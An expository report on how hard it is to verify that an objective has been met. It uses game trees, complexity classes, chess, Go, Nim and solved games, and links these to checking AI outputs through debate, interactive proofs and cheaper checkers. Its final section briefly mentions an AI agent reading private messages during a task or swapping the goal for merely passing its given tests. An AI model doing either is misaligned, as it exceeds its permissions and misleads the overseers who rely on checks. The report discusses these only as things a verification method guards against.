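# Objectives an AI system cannot check: the computational difficulty of verifying that a goal has been met

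## Game trees, checks and classes of difficulty

An objective is the condition or quantity that a system ought to satisfy or maximise, and some objectives are much easier to state than to check. A school timetable without clashes is easy to describe, and a short program can check a proposed timetable for clashes. "Play the move that a perfect player would play" is just as short and exact, but in chess nobody has a procedure that could confirm, with a feasible amount of computation, that a given move in an ordinary middlegame position meets it.

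The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems by scoring their outputs, and the people who oversee these systems have to judge those outputs. Both need a check, meaning a procedure that takes a situation and an output and determines, within a stated limit on computation, whether the output meets the objective. Whether an objective has such a check is partly a mathematical question, and it belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Games are among the field's standard examples and are the easiest place to start.

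### A game tree with four leaves

In a two-player game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, the players take turns, each sees the whole position, and chance plays no part. Poker does not qualify because players cannot see each other's cards. The game tree has the starting position at its root and a branch for every legal move from each position, down to the final positions, called leaves. Each leaf has a number giving the first player's result. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the first player wants a high number and the second a low one.

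In a game of one move and one reply, the first player can go Left or Right, and the second player has two replies to each. The replies to Left give the first player 9 or 2, and the replies to Right give 4 or 3. Backward induction finds the best move by working back from these final results, the leaves of the game tree. The second player will choose the reply worth 2 after Left and the reply worth 3 after Right. The first player therefore goes Right, and the game has a minimax value of 3. At every position, a minimax player picks the move with the best guaranteed result against the strongest possible replies. Against an opponent who chose replies by tossing a coin, Left would be the better move, because it would earn 5.5 on average and Right would earn 3.5.

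To confirm that Right is the minimax move, an observer has to see three of the tree's four leaves. They need both leaves under Right to know that it guarantees 3, and the leaf worth 2 under Left to know that Left guarantees less.

Backward induction works the same way in longer games, one turn at a time, and it shows that every finite game of this kind has a definite value. In chess that value is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. But the tree quickly becomes very large. With two choices at each turn, a 40-turn game has 2⁴⁰ leaves, about 1.1 trillion, and each further turn doubles the number.

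### Affordable, and difficult in the worst case

Whether a game tree with a trillion leaves is too big to search depends on the computer and the year, so complexity theorists instead ask how the work grows as the input gets longer. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the relative difficulty of computing a function depends on the function itself, not on the machine, much as some functions are impossible to compute on any machine.

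An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of length n, its number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as their model of practical computation. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that needs n² steps handles an input of length 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about forty trillion years. The model is rough, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is impractical, and one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes only about a millisecond when n is 20.

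Claims of difficulty in this theory normally concern the worst case. A problem is called hard if no polynomial-time algorithm gives the exact answer on every input, but many inputs, perhaps most of those that come up in practice, may still be easy. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) illustrates this with the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the standard conjectures hold, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest trip for every table of distances, or even a trip within a constant factor of the shortest. The exact problem is still hard when the cities are points on a plane, but a polynomial-time algorithm can then find a trip at most 1% longer than the shortest.

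Worst-case difficulty is not a property of any single finite case. The MIT lecture *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games* illustrates this with chess. On the ordinary board, deciding who can force a win takes constant time because the board never grows, though the constant is large. Theorems about the difficulty of chess are about versions on n by n boards, so they are fairly indirect evidence about the real game.

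### Six classes

Complexity classes group yes/no questions. This is less restrictive than it seems, because a series of yes/no answers often determines a full solution. For example, someone who could always tell whether a set of constraints has a solution could find one by trying values for the first variable until the answer is yes, then doing the same for each remaining variable.

Two of the examples below use Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not".

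| Class | What puts a question in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Does this road network connect town A to town B? |
| NP | Every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time check accepts | Is there a round trip through these cities of length at most k? |
| coNP | Every no answer has such a certificate | Is this formula true for every setting of its variables? |
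| Σ₂P | It has the form "is there an x such that for every y …", with a polynomial-time check at the end | Is there a formula of at most k symbols that agrees with this one on every setting? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | Can the first player force a win in this game of n turns? |
| EXP | An algorithm answers it in exponential time, that is, within 2 to the power of some polynomial in n | Does this program stop within T steps, with T given in decimal digits? |

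A certificate is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For the round-trip problem, the certificate is the trip itself, which can be checked by adding up the distances, confirming that no city is missing, and comparing the total with k. Arora and Barak define a problem as being in NP if there is a polynomial-time program M, the verifier, such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when M accepts the pair (x, u) for some certificate u, a string of polynomial length. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can work out the answer unaided needs no certificate.

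The definition guarantees that u exists when the answer is yes, but it doesn't provide a way to find u or a quick way to verify a no answer. Showing by brute force that no round trip is short enough means checking every candidate, and the number of candidates is exponential. Some NP problems, called NP-complete, are as hard as any in the class. Around 1971 Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that any NP problem can be translated in polynomial time into satisfiability, the question of whether some setting of the variables makes a given formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would therefore put all of NP in P.

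In coNP, unlike NP, the short certificate shows that a claim is false. For example, one setting that makes a formula false is enough to refute the claim that the formula is always true, but nobody knows of a certificate supporting that claim that is always short. Arora and Barak describe a mistake that students make here. They reason that "this formula is never true" must be in NP, since a machine could guess a setting and accept if the formula comes out false. But such a setting shows only that the formula is not always true. The machine would also accept nearly every formula that is sometimes true, because nearly all of those are false under at least one setting.

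Σ₂P combines the two kinds of claim, and a certificate is no longer enough to check them. Suppose someone claims that a long formula has a shorter equivalent and hands over the shorter one as the x. The checker must still confirm that the two formulas agree on every setting of their variables. This is a coNP question, so the checker may be unable to verify the proposed answer.

### From puzzles to games

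If a player can reach the goal of a one-player puzzle within n moves, the list of moves is a short certificate of that fact. With an opponent, a list is not enough, because the right second move depends on the reply to the first. The question becomes whether there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply, and so on, the first player wins.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other before a judge, orders the classes by the length of this chain. With no steps, only a polynomial-time check, the class is P. A single "there is" gives NP. Adding one "for every" gives Σ₂P, and each further alternation goes up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of alternations can grow polynomially with the input size n, the class is PSPACE.

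The obvious certificate for a forced win is a complete strategy, with an answer to every sequence of the opponent's replies. Such a strategy is far too long, because if the opponent has two replies at each of 30 turns, it has to cover 2³⁰ lines of play, over a billion. A shorter certificate might exist, and whether one always does is the question of whether NP equals PSPACE.

Such a game can be played on a logical formula. Two players set its variables in a fixed order, and one wants the formula to end up true while the other wants it false. Suppose the formula is "x and y differ". If the player who wants it false must set x first, the opponent sets y to the opposite value and wins. If the player who wants it true must set x first, the opponent sets y to the same value and wins. Deciding which player can force a win, given a formula and an order, is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, as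 satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem.

*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) starts from a theorem of Chandra and colleagues that PSPACE, the class of questions a machine can answer in polynomial memory, is exactly the class of questions that amount to asking who wins a perfect-information game of polynomial length with a polynomial-time referee. One direction of the proof uses backward induction. The machine follows one line of play to its end, keeping a partial result for each turn, then erases what it no longer needs and reuses the space for the next line. Memory therefore grows with the length of the game, while time grows with the number of leaves in the game tree.

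Replacing the perfect opponent with one who just tosses coins does not remove the difficulty. Feigenbaum also reports Christos Papadimitriou's result that in these "games against nature", deciding whether the first player can win with probability at least one half is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### What is proved and what is believed

P is contained in both NP and coNP, and both of those are contained in Σ₂P. Σ₂P is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many internal states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it has repeated a state and will loop forever.

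P and EXP are provably different. A machine with exponential time can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own text and then give the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match this machine on all inputs, because the two give different answers on the program's own text. The program-stopping problem in the table is in EXP and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, NP from coNP, NP from PSPACE and NP from EXP, but there is no generally accepted proof of any of these. Because P is known to differ from EXP, at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP must be strictly larger than the one before it. NP also cannot equal both P and EXP, so at least one of the conjectures "P differs from NP" and "NP differs from EXP" is true, though it is not known which, or whether both are.

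The case for P ≠ NP rests largely on decades of failure to find fast algorithms for thousands of NP-complete problems. That is decent evidence, but little has been proved. Arora and Barak wrote in 2007 that no one could rule out an algorithm that solves satisfiability in time proportional to the length of the formula. They also show that if P equalled NP, every fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂P, would collapse into P. PSPACE might still be larger than P. For NP to equal PSPACE, every true claim that a player can force a win would need short, easily checked evidence, and *PSPACE-Complete Problems*, a set of course notes, raises the question of what such evidence could look like.

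The nearest recent advance concerns a different pair of classes, VP and VNP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the two differ, a conjecture about computing polynomials by additions and multiplications that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Theorists have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It does not settle P versus NP, as Anthropic's paper states in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Both companies supplied formal versions that a program can check step by step. A formal proof is a certificate in the NP sense, but it certifies only the statement in the formal file. According to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy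 VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks such a proof still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as a move for every position a player might face in a game. A reward is a number that a training process assigns to what the system did. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For a board game, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, which a program can determine from the final position. A person or program has to compute the reward repeatedly during training, so it can depend only on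 things that are feasible to compute. For this reason, Irving and colleagues liken reinforcement learning to NP, in that the system may find answers its human supervisor never could, provided the supervisor can judge them afterwards. The analogy is loose, because NP requires only that a good answer exist, while a training algorithm has to find it.

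## Why a player cannot check that its move is the minimax move

The instruction "output what a minimax player would output" sets the goal of perfect play, but in most chess positions a player cannot check whether its move meets that goal.

### Stating the goal exactly

Let v(p) be the value of a position p for the player about to move. It is 1 if that player can force a win, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 otherwise, so endless play counts as a draw. The rules of the game give the value of a finished position. For any other position, write p·m for the position after the move m. The opponent moves next there, so the sign changes:

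v(p) = the largest value of −v(p·m) over all legal moves m.

A move m is a minimax move if −v(p·m) = v(p), which means that no other move has a better guaranteed result.

Moves often tie for best. In a lost position, for example, every legal move is a minimax move because they all lose. A tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the tied move that comes first alphabetically in chess notation, can narrow the goal to a single move. A looser version of the goal accepts any tied move and is the more natural standard for judging a player. Anyone who could check the looser version could also check the strict one, by confirming that the chosen move passes the looser check and that no alphabetically earlier legal move does.

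A program of a few dozen lines can follow this rule on a board of any size, but in chess it would run for longer than the age of the universe. A lookup table answers at once but needs an entry for every position. The blog post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares the two in tic-tac-toe, where a minimax program and a complete table play identically. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly and the table plays terribly. A short program like this is useful because it carries the goal over to new rules and larger boards, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular move meets the goal.

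### A check on moves would solve positions

In a game without draws, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent (Fraenkel, 1996, *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*). Confirming that White's move wins therefore requires showing that the resulting position is lost for Black, which is the same kind of question one turn later.

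Conversely, a fast check for winning moves would give a fast method for deciding whether White can force a win. White can force a win if at least one legal move wins, so the method would apply the check to each legal move in turn. On an n by n board there are fewer than 4n³ legal moves to check, since there are n² squares and even a queen has at most 4(n − 1) moves.

Checking that a move is a minimax move only requires comparing moves, not computing their values, but it can still require determining whether the position is lost. Suppose one legal move is a blunder that allows immediate checkmate. That blunder is a minimax move only if every alternative also loses, so checking whether it is one would also determine whether the position is lost.

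In ordinary chess, direct search is infeasible from most positions. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers answer 169-year-old chess puzzle* (2017) puts the number of possible games at 10¹²⁰ and the number of ways to play the first four moves on both sides at nearly 319 billion, or about 27 choices per turn. A machine that had searched 10¹⁸ games a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

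A checker can prove that a position has value v without seeing the whole tree. It needs only one strategy that guarantees the player at least v and an opposing strategy that holds the player to at most v. If there are b choices at every turn and d turns, with d even, each strategy leads to b^(d/2) final positions, because it fixes one side's moves and allows for every move by the other. The two strategies share one final position, so the checker needs 2b^(d/2) − 1 in total. For the tree with two choices and two turns, this gives three leaves, the number an observer needed there. For chess, it reduces about 10¹²⁰ final positions to about 10⁶⁰, which is still far too many to check.

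A list of moves cannot serve as the certificate, because a strategy has to answer every reply. If White claims a forced mate in ten, Black will reply nine times before the end. With 27 possible replies each time, the full strategy has 27⁹ lines, or about 7.6 trillion. Any one of these lines proves only that White wins if Black plays the replies in it. Showing that a move does not win has the same problem, because a defence must also answer everything White might try.

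### What the theorems say

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on an n by n board, no method of avoiding the search always runs in polynomial time. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, by Demaine and Hearn, describes the result for arbitrary positions in which each side has one king and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. Deciding who can force checkmate is then EXP-complete, meaning that it belongs to EXP and is as hard as anything in EXP. Since P and EXP are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm answers the question correctly for every position. By the argument about legal moves, no polynomial-time check for winning moves exists either. Demaine and Hearn call results of this type "one of the few types of true lower bounds in complexity theory", because they do not depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

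The theorem rules out any polynomial-time program that checks whether a move in n by n chess is winning from the position and the move alone. A fast check might still be possible if the program were also given a short certificate. Researchers believe that not every winning move has a certificate that can be verified in polynomial time, because otherwise an EXP-complete problem would lie in NP and NP would equal EXP, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

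*Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) sets out how deciding whether White can force a win within k moves gets harder as k grows. For a fixed k, a checker can try every line of play in polynomial time, although the exponent rises with k. If k can grow as a polynomial in the size of the board, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If k can be exponential in the size of the board, or has no limit, the problem is EXP-complete.

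The rules against endless play have the same kind of effect. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) surveys the known results. They use one class beyond EXP, called EXPSPACE, which contains the questions a machine can answer with an exponential amount of memory.

| Game on an n by n board | Rule about long games | Deciding who can force a win |
|---|---|---|
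| Chess, checkers | Draw after polynomially many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess, checkers | No limit | EXP-complete |
| Chess, checkers | No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go, Japanese rules | Limited ban on retaking a stone at once | EXP-complete |
| Go, Chinese rules | No position may occur twice | Open |

Ordinary chess has a fifty-move rule, under which a long stretch without a capture or a pawn move leads to a draw. Its closest generalisation is therefore in the first row of the table, where no one has proved that a fast check is impossible. A polynomial-time check there would imply P = PSPACE, which Demaine and Hearn regard as even less likely than P = NP. The impossibility has been proved unconditionally for the version of chess in which games may last exponentially many moves. People who cite "chess is EXP-complete" as a fact about ordinary chess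 usually omit this distinction.

Banning repeated positions makes games finite but harder to solve because, as Bläser and Czerner explain, the players have to keep track of the whole history. The same board can be won after one history and lost after another, so a check that receives only the board lacks information it needs. They prove that Go under Chinese rules is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes a small circuit that computes whether any given position has already occurred. J. M. Robson settled the complexity of Go under Japanese rules in 1983 and raised the question for Chinese rules in 1984, which remains open without that circuit.

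Proofs of this kind build one game inside another. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO is Polynominal-Space Hard*, start from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. They convert it into a game of moving a marker along the arrows of a diagram without revisiting a point. Each variable becomes a fork, and the player who would have set that variable chooses the branch. Then they lay the diagram out on a Go board. Black has almost surrounded an enormous group of White's stones, and the only gap leads into corridors that follow the diagram. White wins if the group connects to safe stones along the corridors, and Black wins by capturing it. A player who leaves the intended path loses within a few moves.

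In the constructed position, Black can force a win exactly when the player who wants the formula to be true can force it to be true. So a fast way to judge Go positions would also solve the formula game quickly, and that game is PSPACE-complete. Robson's stronger result also uses fights over single stones that the players can take and retake, which allow exponentially long games.

These constructed positions look nothing like positions from real games. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's remark that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions". Lichtenstein and Sipser say their theorem has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. The theorems are worst-case results, so they leave open whether the positions that come up between good players are easier.

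### The same sentence in Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. "Output what a minimax player would output" is just as good a description of perfect play here, but a player can check that its move fits the description with one line of arithmetic.

In a game of Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the heaps in binary are 011, 100 and 101. Their sum without carrying, in which a column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, is 010. A minimax player reduces the heap of 3 to 1, because 001, 100 and 101 add up to 000. This is the only winning move, because reaching 000 by changing another heap would mean increasing the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7, which the rules do not allow. The player can confirm this before moving, and an observer can confirm it afterwards, with equally little effort.

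It works because a player who must move when the sum is zero will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Any move changes exactly one heap, so at least one column changes and the sum is no longer zero. A player who faces a nonzero sum can always make it zero by finding the leftmost column where the sum has a 1, choosing a heap that also has a 1 there, and flipping that heap's digits wherever the sum has a 1. The heap gets smaller, so the move is legal. If the opponent always replies this way, a player who faces a zero sum will face one again at every later turn, until no counters are left. This proof covers every position, so the checker never has to look ahead.

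The size of a game has little to do with how hard it is to check a move. Nim with twenty heaps of 999,999 counters has 10¹²⁰ positions, as many as the usual estimate for the number of chess games, yet a player can check any move by adding twenty binary numbers of twenty digits without carrying. Fraenkel uses Nim to refute the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. He also asks whether chess might have an easy strategy that nobody has noticed. He and Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time strategy exists for unbounded chess on an n by n board.

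A game's description also does not show whether the game is easy or hard to solve. Demaine and Hearn describe two games on a network in which one player tries to connect two given points and the other tries to prevent it. The games differ only in whether the players take turns claiming links or junctions. A polynomial-time algorithm finds who wins when they claim links, but deciding who wins when they claim junctions is PSPACE-complete.

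### Games that computers have solved

Without a formula like Nim's, a player can still check its move if the game is small enough. In tic-tac-toe, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a laptop can go through them all almost instantly.

A chess program can check its moves near the end of the game, when few pieces remain. It uses an endgame table, which lists every position with a given small set of pieces and records the result under perfect play. A program builds the table backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won position. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. To check a move, the program looks up the position that the move leads to. These tables contain wins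 that no human would find, including one with six pieces on the board that takes 243 moves.

A table also has to be correct. Fraenkel points out that when play can return to earlier positions, as it can in chess but not in Nim, a set of labels can satisfy the rules for won and lost everywhere and still be wrong. Suppose two positions each have a single legal move, which leads to the other. Labelling one "lost" and the other "won" is consistent with the rules, but both are draws because play between them never ends. The remedy is to attach a counter, such as the number of moves to the win, that must decrease as the winner makes progress. The counter also stops a player from repeatedly choosing moves that preserve the win without ever winning.

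*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) lists three degrees to which a game can be solved. In an ultra-weakly solved game, people know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves that result from the starting position with reasonable computing power. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

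The weakest degree of solving a game, knowing who wins from the starting position, gives a player little help in checking a move. Hex is an example. Two players fill cells on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. There are no ties. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The proof holds for a board of any size, but it does not identify a winning move, and deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.

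Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, Schaeffer puts the search space at 5 × 10²⁰ and says that dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989, apart from a gap of a few years.

Takizawa claims that Othello is a draw too. Othello has around 10⁵⁸ possible games but only around 10²⁸ positions, because many games pass through the same position. He first had a strong Othello program estimate the value of all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images as one. From these he picked 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would prove the draw. Proving those values required results for about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and the program searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to get them. The paper also prints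 one game of perfect play, which is 60 moves long. The other results cover games in which a player deviates from it.

The claim is probably correct, but confirming it independently by repeating the calculation would take about 1,300 years on one 3 GHz processor core at the speed Takizawa reports. He says he cannot entirely rule out hardware errors, but argues that they are unlikely to have changed the final result. He has published his data and programs so that others can recalculate any part.

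A weak solution also does not let a player check its move in every position. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but he does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's mistake. If the opponent blunders into a lost position, the program may choose a move that only draws. That move is not a minimax move, and the player could not tell this from the solution. Checking moves in every position requires a strong solution, which Takizawa considers intractable for Othello.

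### Real chess is finite

One objection to relying on these theorems is that people play on a single size of board. Lichtenstein and Sipser raise this objection to their own result, noting that a large enough table could in principle contain a winning strategy for the 19 by 19 board.

The theorems rule out a polynomial-time counterpart of Nim's arithmetic for unbounded chess on boards of all sizes, but not a shortcut that depends on some peculiarity of the eight by eight board. A game that is hard on large boards can also be solvable at its usual size. On boards of arbitrary size, checkers without a draw rule is EXP-complete and Othello is PSPACE-complete, yet computers have apparently solved both games from the standard starting position.

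The argument that a player cannot check ordinary chess moves therefore rests mostly on practical limits. The search is too large for any known method, and decades of effort have produced complete tables only for endings. Schaeffer says in Rubery's column that chess will stay unsolved for a very long time without a fundamentally new breakthrough. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but suspects that faster computers will not be enough. This is good evidence about the present and the near future, but it is weaker than a theorem.

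### Players that compute the move

An agent that runs the minimax calculation to the end does not need to check its move separately, except to guard against errors in the program or the machine. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the search that finds the move also establishes that the move is best.

Except near the end of a game, no chess program can check that its move is the minimax move. In *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), Shannon proposed that a program should look ahead a limited number of turns and then use a formula to estimate how good each resulting position is. Such a program applies the minimax rule exactly, but to estimated values. Repeating the search can confirm that its move is best according to the estimates, and searching deeper may lead it to choose a different move, but neither shows whether the move is best in the game itself.

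A player that cannot check its moves may still play the minimax move most of the time. Even a program that chose at random would play a minimax move in every lost position, because every move there loses. Where an endgame table exists, researchers can check an engine's moves against it. Elsewhere, a strong engine could be right in nearly every position it meets without anyone being able to list the exceptions.

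Even if a player had searched the whole tree, its evidence would be the full strategy, which is far too long for an observer with less computing power to read. The observer might do better by questioning the player, which is the idea behind debate.

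## Verifiable and unverifiable objectives

A player told to "play the minimax move" can check whether a move qualifies in Nim but, with present methods, cannot do so in most chess positions. To distinguish these cases, a definition of a verifiable objective has to specify the computation available to the checker as well as the goal.

### A relation and a budget

An objective is a relation G(x, y) between a situation x, such as a chess position, and an output y, such as a move. The relation holds for some pairs and fails for the rest. For a school timetable, x lists the teachers, classes and rooms, y is a proposed timetable, and G(x, y) holds if nobody has to be in two places at once. For perfect play in chess, x is a position p, y is a move m, and G(p, m) holds if −v(p·m) = v(p). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) expresses the same idea by giving every prompt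 x a set of correct responses.

An objective is verifiable within a budget of T steps if some procedure V takes any pair (x, y), correctly determines whether G(x, y) holds, and stops after at most T steps. The budget can be a fixed number, such as a billion steps, or a formula, such as n², that grows with the input length n.

V has to be correct for every pair. If it only had to be correct for a single chess position and move, checking would be trivial, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" would give the right answer in one step, though nobody would know which one to trust. A table of the minimax moves in every chess position would also give answers quickly, and it exists as a mathematical object, but nobody can compute or store it. The checker must therefore be able to obtain V, as well as run it, with the resources it has.

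Some objectives provably cannot be checked within the budget, such as finding winning moves in unbounded chess on an n by n board with a polynomial budget. For others, such as finding the minimax move in ordinary chess, nobody knows of a check that fits the budget. This report calls both kinds unverifiable, but only the second can become verifiable when someone finds a better algorithm. In 2002, for instance, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first way of recognising prime numbers that always finishes in polynomial time, never makes an error and relies on no unproved hypothesis.

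The idea of defining a problem by its test goes back to the beginnings of AI research. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on a wrong one. Perfect play in chess is well-defined by this standard because backward induction is a finite test. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* points out that anyone with a mechanical test can solve a problem by trying all possible answers in order. McCarthy compared this method to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. The proposal adds that researchers need a measure of the efficiency of a calculation to rule out such inefficient methods.

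He also remarked that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, including those with fairly satisfactory answers but no way of deciding in a reasonable time whether an answer can be improved. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) calls a task "auto-verifiable" if one polynomial-time program can test whether each action is allowed and another can score the final state. Planning a round trip through a list of cities meets this definition, with the total distance as the score. But the score does not show whether a shorter trip exists, and there is no known fast way to check that a trip is the shortest.

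### Who checks, and with what help

Multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the textbook method. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of solutions, says that verifying a matrix product offers no shortcut comparable to the one for checking a Sudoku solution.

Checking that the matrix product AB equals C by textbook recomputation would exceed a limit of 100 million multiplications, but in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check that carries a tiny risk of error. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. This takes about 3 million multiplications. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns produce a mismatch, so 20 rounds with independently chosen columns miss an error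 less than once in a million times. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, which is within the limit.

The checker may itself be a language model. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) argues that the work a model of a given size does on a prompt of N tokens (word fragments) grows only as N², so the model cannot correctly carry out checks that need more. A checker's computation does limit what it can verify, but the practical limit is less clear. A model has more computation available if it writes out long intermediate working or runs a separate program. The theorem behind the argument also shows only that some problems need more time, not which everyday checks are among them.

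A checker can also give up some accuracy to lower its cost. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets the cost of two small language models at 0.10 and 0.20 per check, and of a trusted check at 1. With 0.35 to spend per answer, an operator could run the cheaper model on every answer and send a quarter of them for the trusted check. The small models make mistakes, so the paper measures how often the system accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Such a system does not meet the strict definition of a check, but it may be all that an operator's budget allows.

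A certificate can also make checking easier. In 1975, before the 2002 algorithm, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For 7, the certificate consists of the number 3 and the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. The checker divides 3⁶, 3³ and 3² by 7 and gets remainders of 1, 6 and 2. Only a prime can give a remainder of 1 for the first power and not for the others. For a large prime p, writing the certificate requires factoring p − 1, which may be very hard, but checking it remains easy.

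A checker who can ask questions may be able to verify more than one who cannot. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who saw no difference would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million.

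Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE claim this way, including the claim that a player can force a win in a game of n turns. The theorem does not make chess moves checkable in practice, because answering the checker's questions may require an enormous calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies interactive proofs for a checker who has a description of a computation but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves open what to do when the checker does not even have the description, as when people train an AI system to do a task they cannot do themselves.

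### Before the act, after it, or never

The timing of a check matters as much as the computation it requires. An agent that has to find two factors of 8,051 can multiply candidates before it answers, so it can discard 81 and 99, whose product is 8,019, and keep 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051.

An agent that has to win a game of chess cannot check whether a move meets that objective before playing it, because the result depends on the opponent's later replies. If x is the current position, y is the agent's move and z is the opponent's replies, the objective is a relation G(x, y, z), and the agent has to choose y before z exists. Once the game is over, a short program can apply the rules to the final position and determine who won.

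The result still does not show whether the player chose minimax moves. In the game tree with four leaves, Left is a mistake, but if the second player then makes a mistake too, the first player gets 9 instead of the 3 that perfect play guarantees. In chess, a player can win after a blunder that the opponent missed, or lose after playing perfectly from a lost position. The finished game is only one line of the tree, and outside the positions that endgame tables cover, players rarely have enough computing power to check the others, even years later.

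An agent can discard bad candidates only if it can check them before it acts. Suppose each candidate independently has a 10% chance of meeting the objective. An agent that can check 50 of them in advance will find a good one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An agent that learns the result only after acting has to commit to one candidate, and succeeds 10% of the time, though the result may help it choose better later.

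Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a similar distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and gets full feedback on a single outcome. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, describes a selection counterpart to the missile, a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back until they find the target. Demski observes that selection turns into control as the resources needed to evaluate candidates go to infinity, because the agent has to output one candidate without filtering.

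Many agents test possible plans or actions in a model before they act. An architect compares blueprints before construction, and a chess program examines many moves before it plays one. These tests show only that a plan or action does well in the model. A bridge that stands in a simulation may still fall when built if the simulation leaves out the wind.

Whether a check comes before or after the act also depends on what counts as the act. If an AI system writes code in an isolated copy of a company's computers, the company can test the code before using it, whereas the same test on code written on the live computers comes after any damage.

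*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method for checking finished tasks that separates evidence in the files the system delivered from evidence in the record of its actions. Some conditions can be confirmed only from the record. For example, the files may show that a new database works, but not whether the system read private messages along the way. The method derives the conditions for success from the task and facts about the starting state, without access to the system's answer or its record. This prevents the system from replacing the goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.

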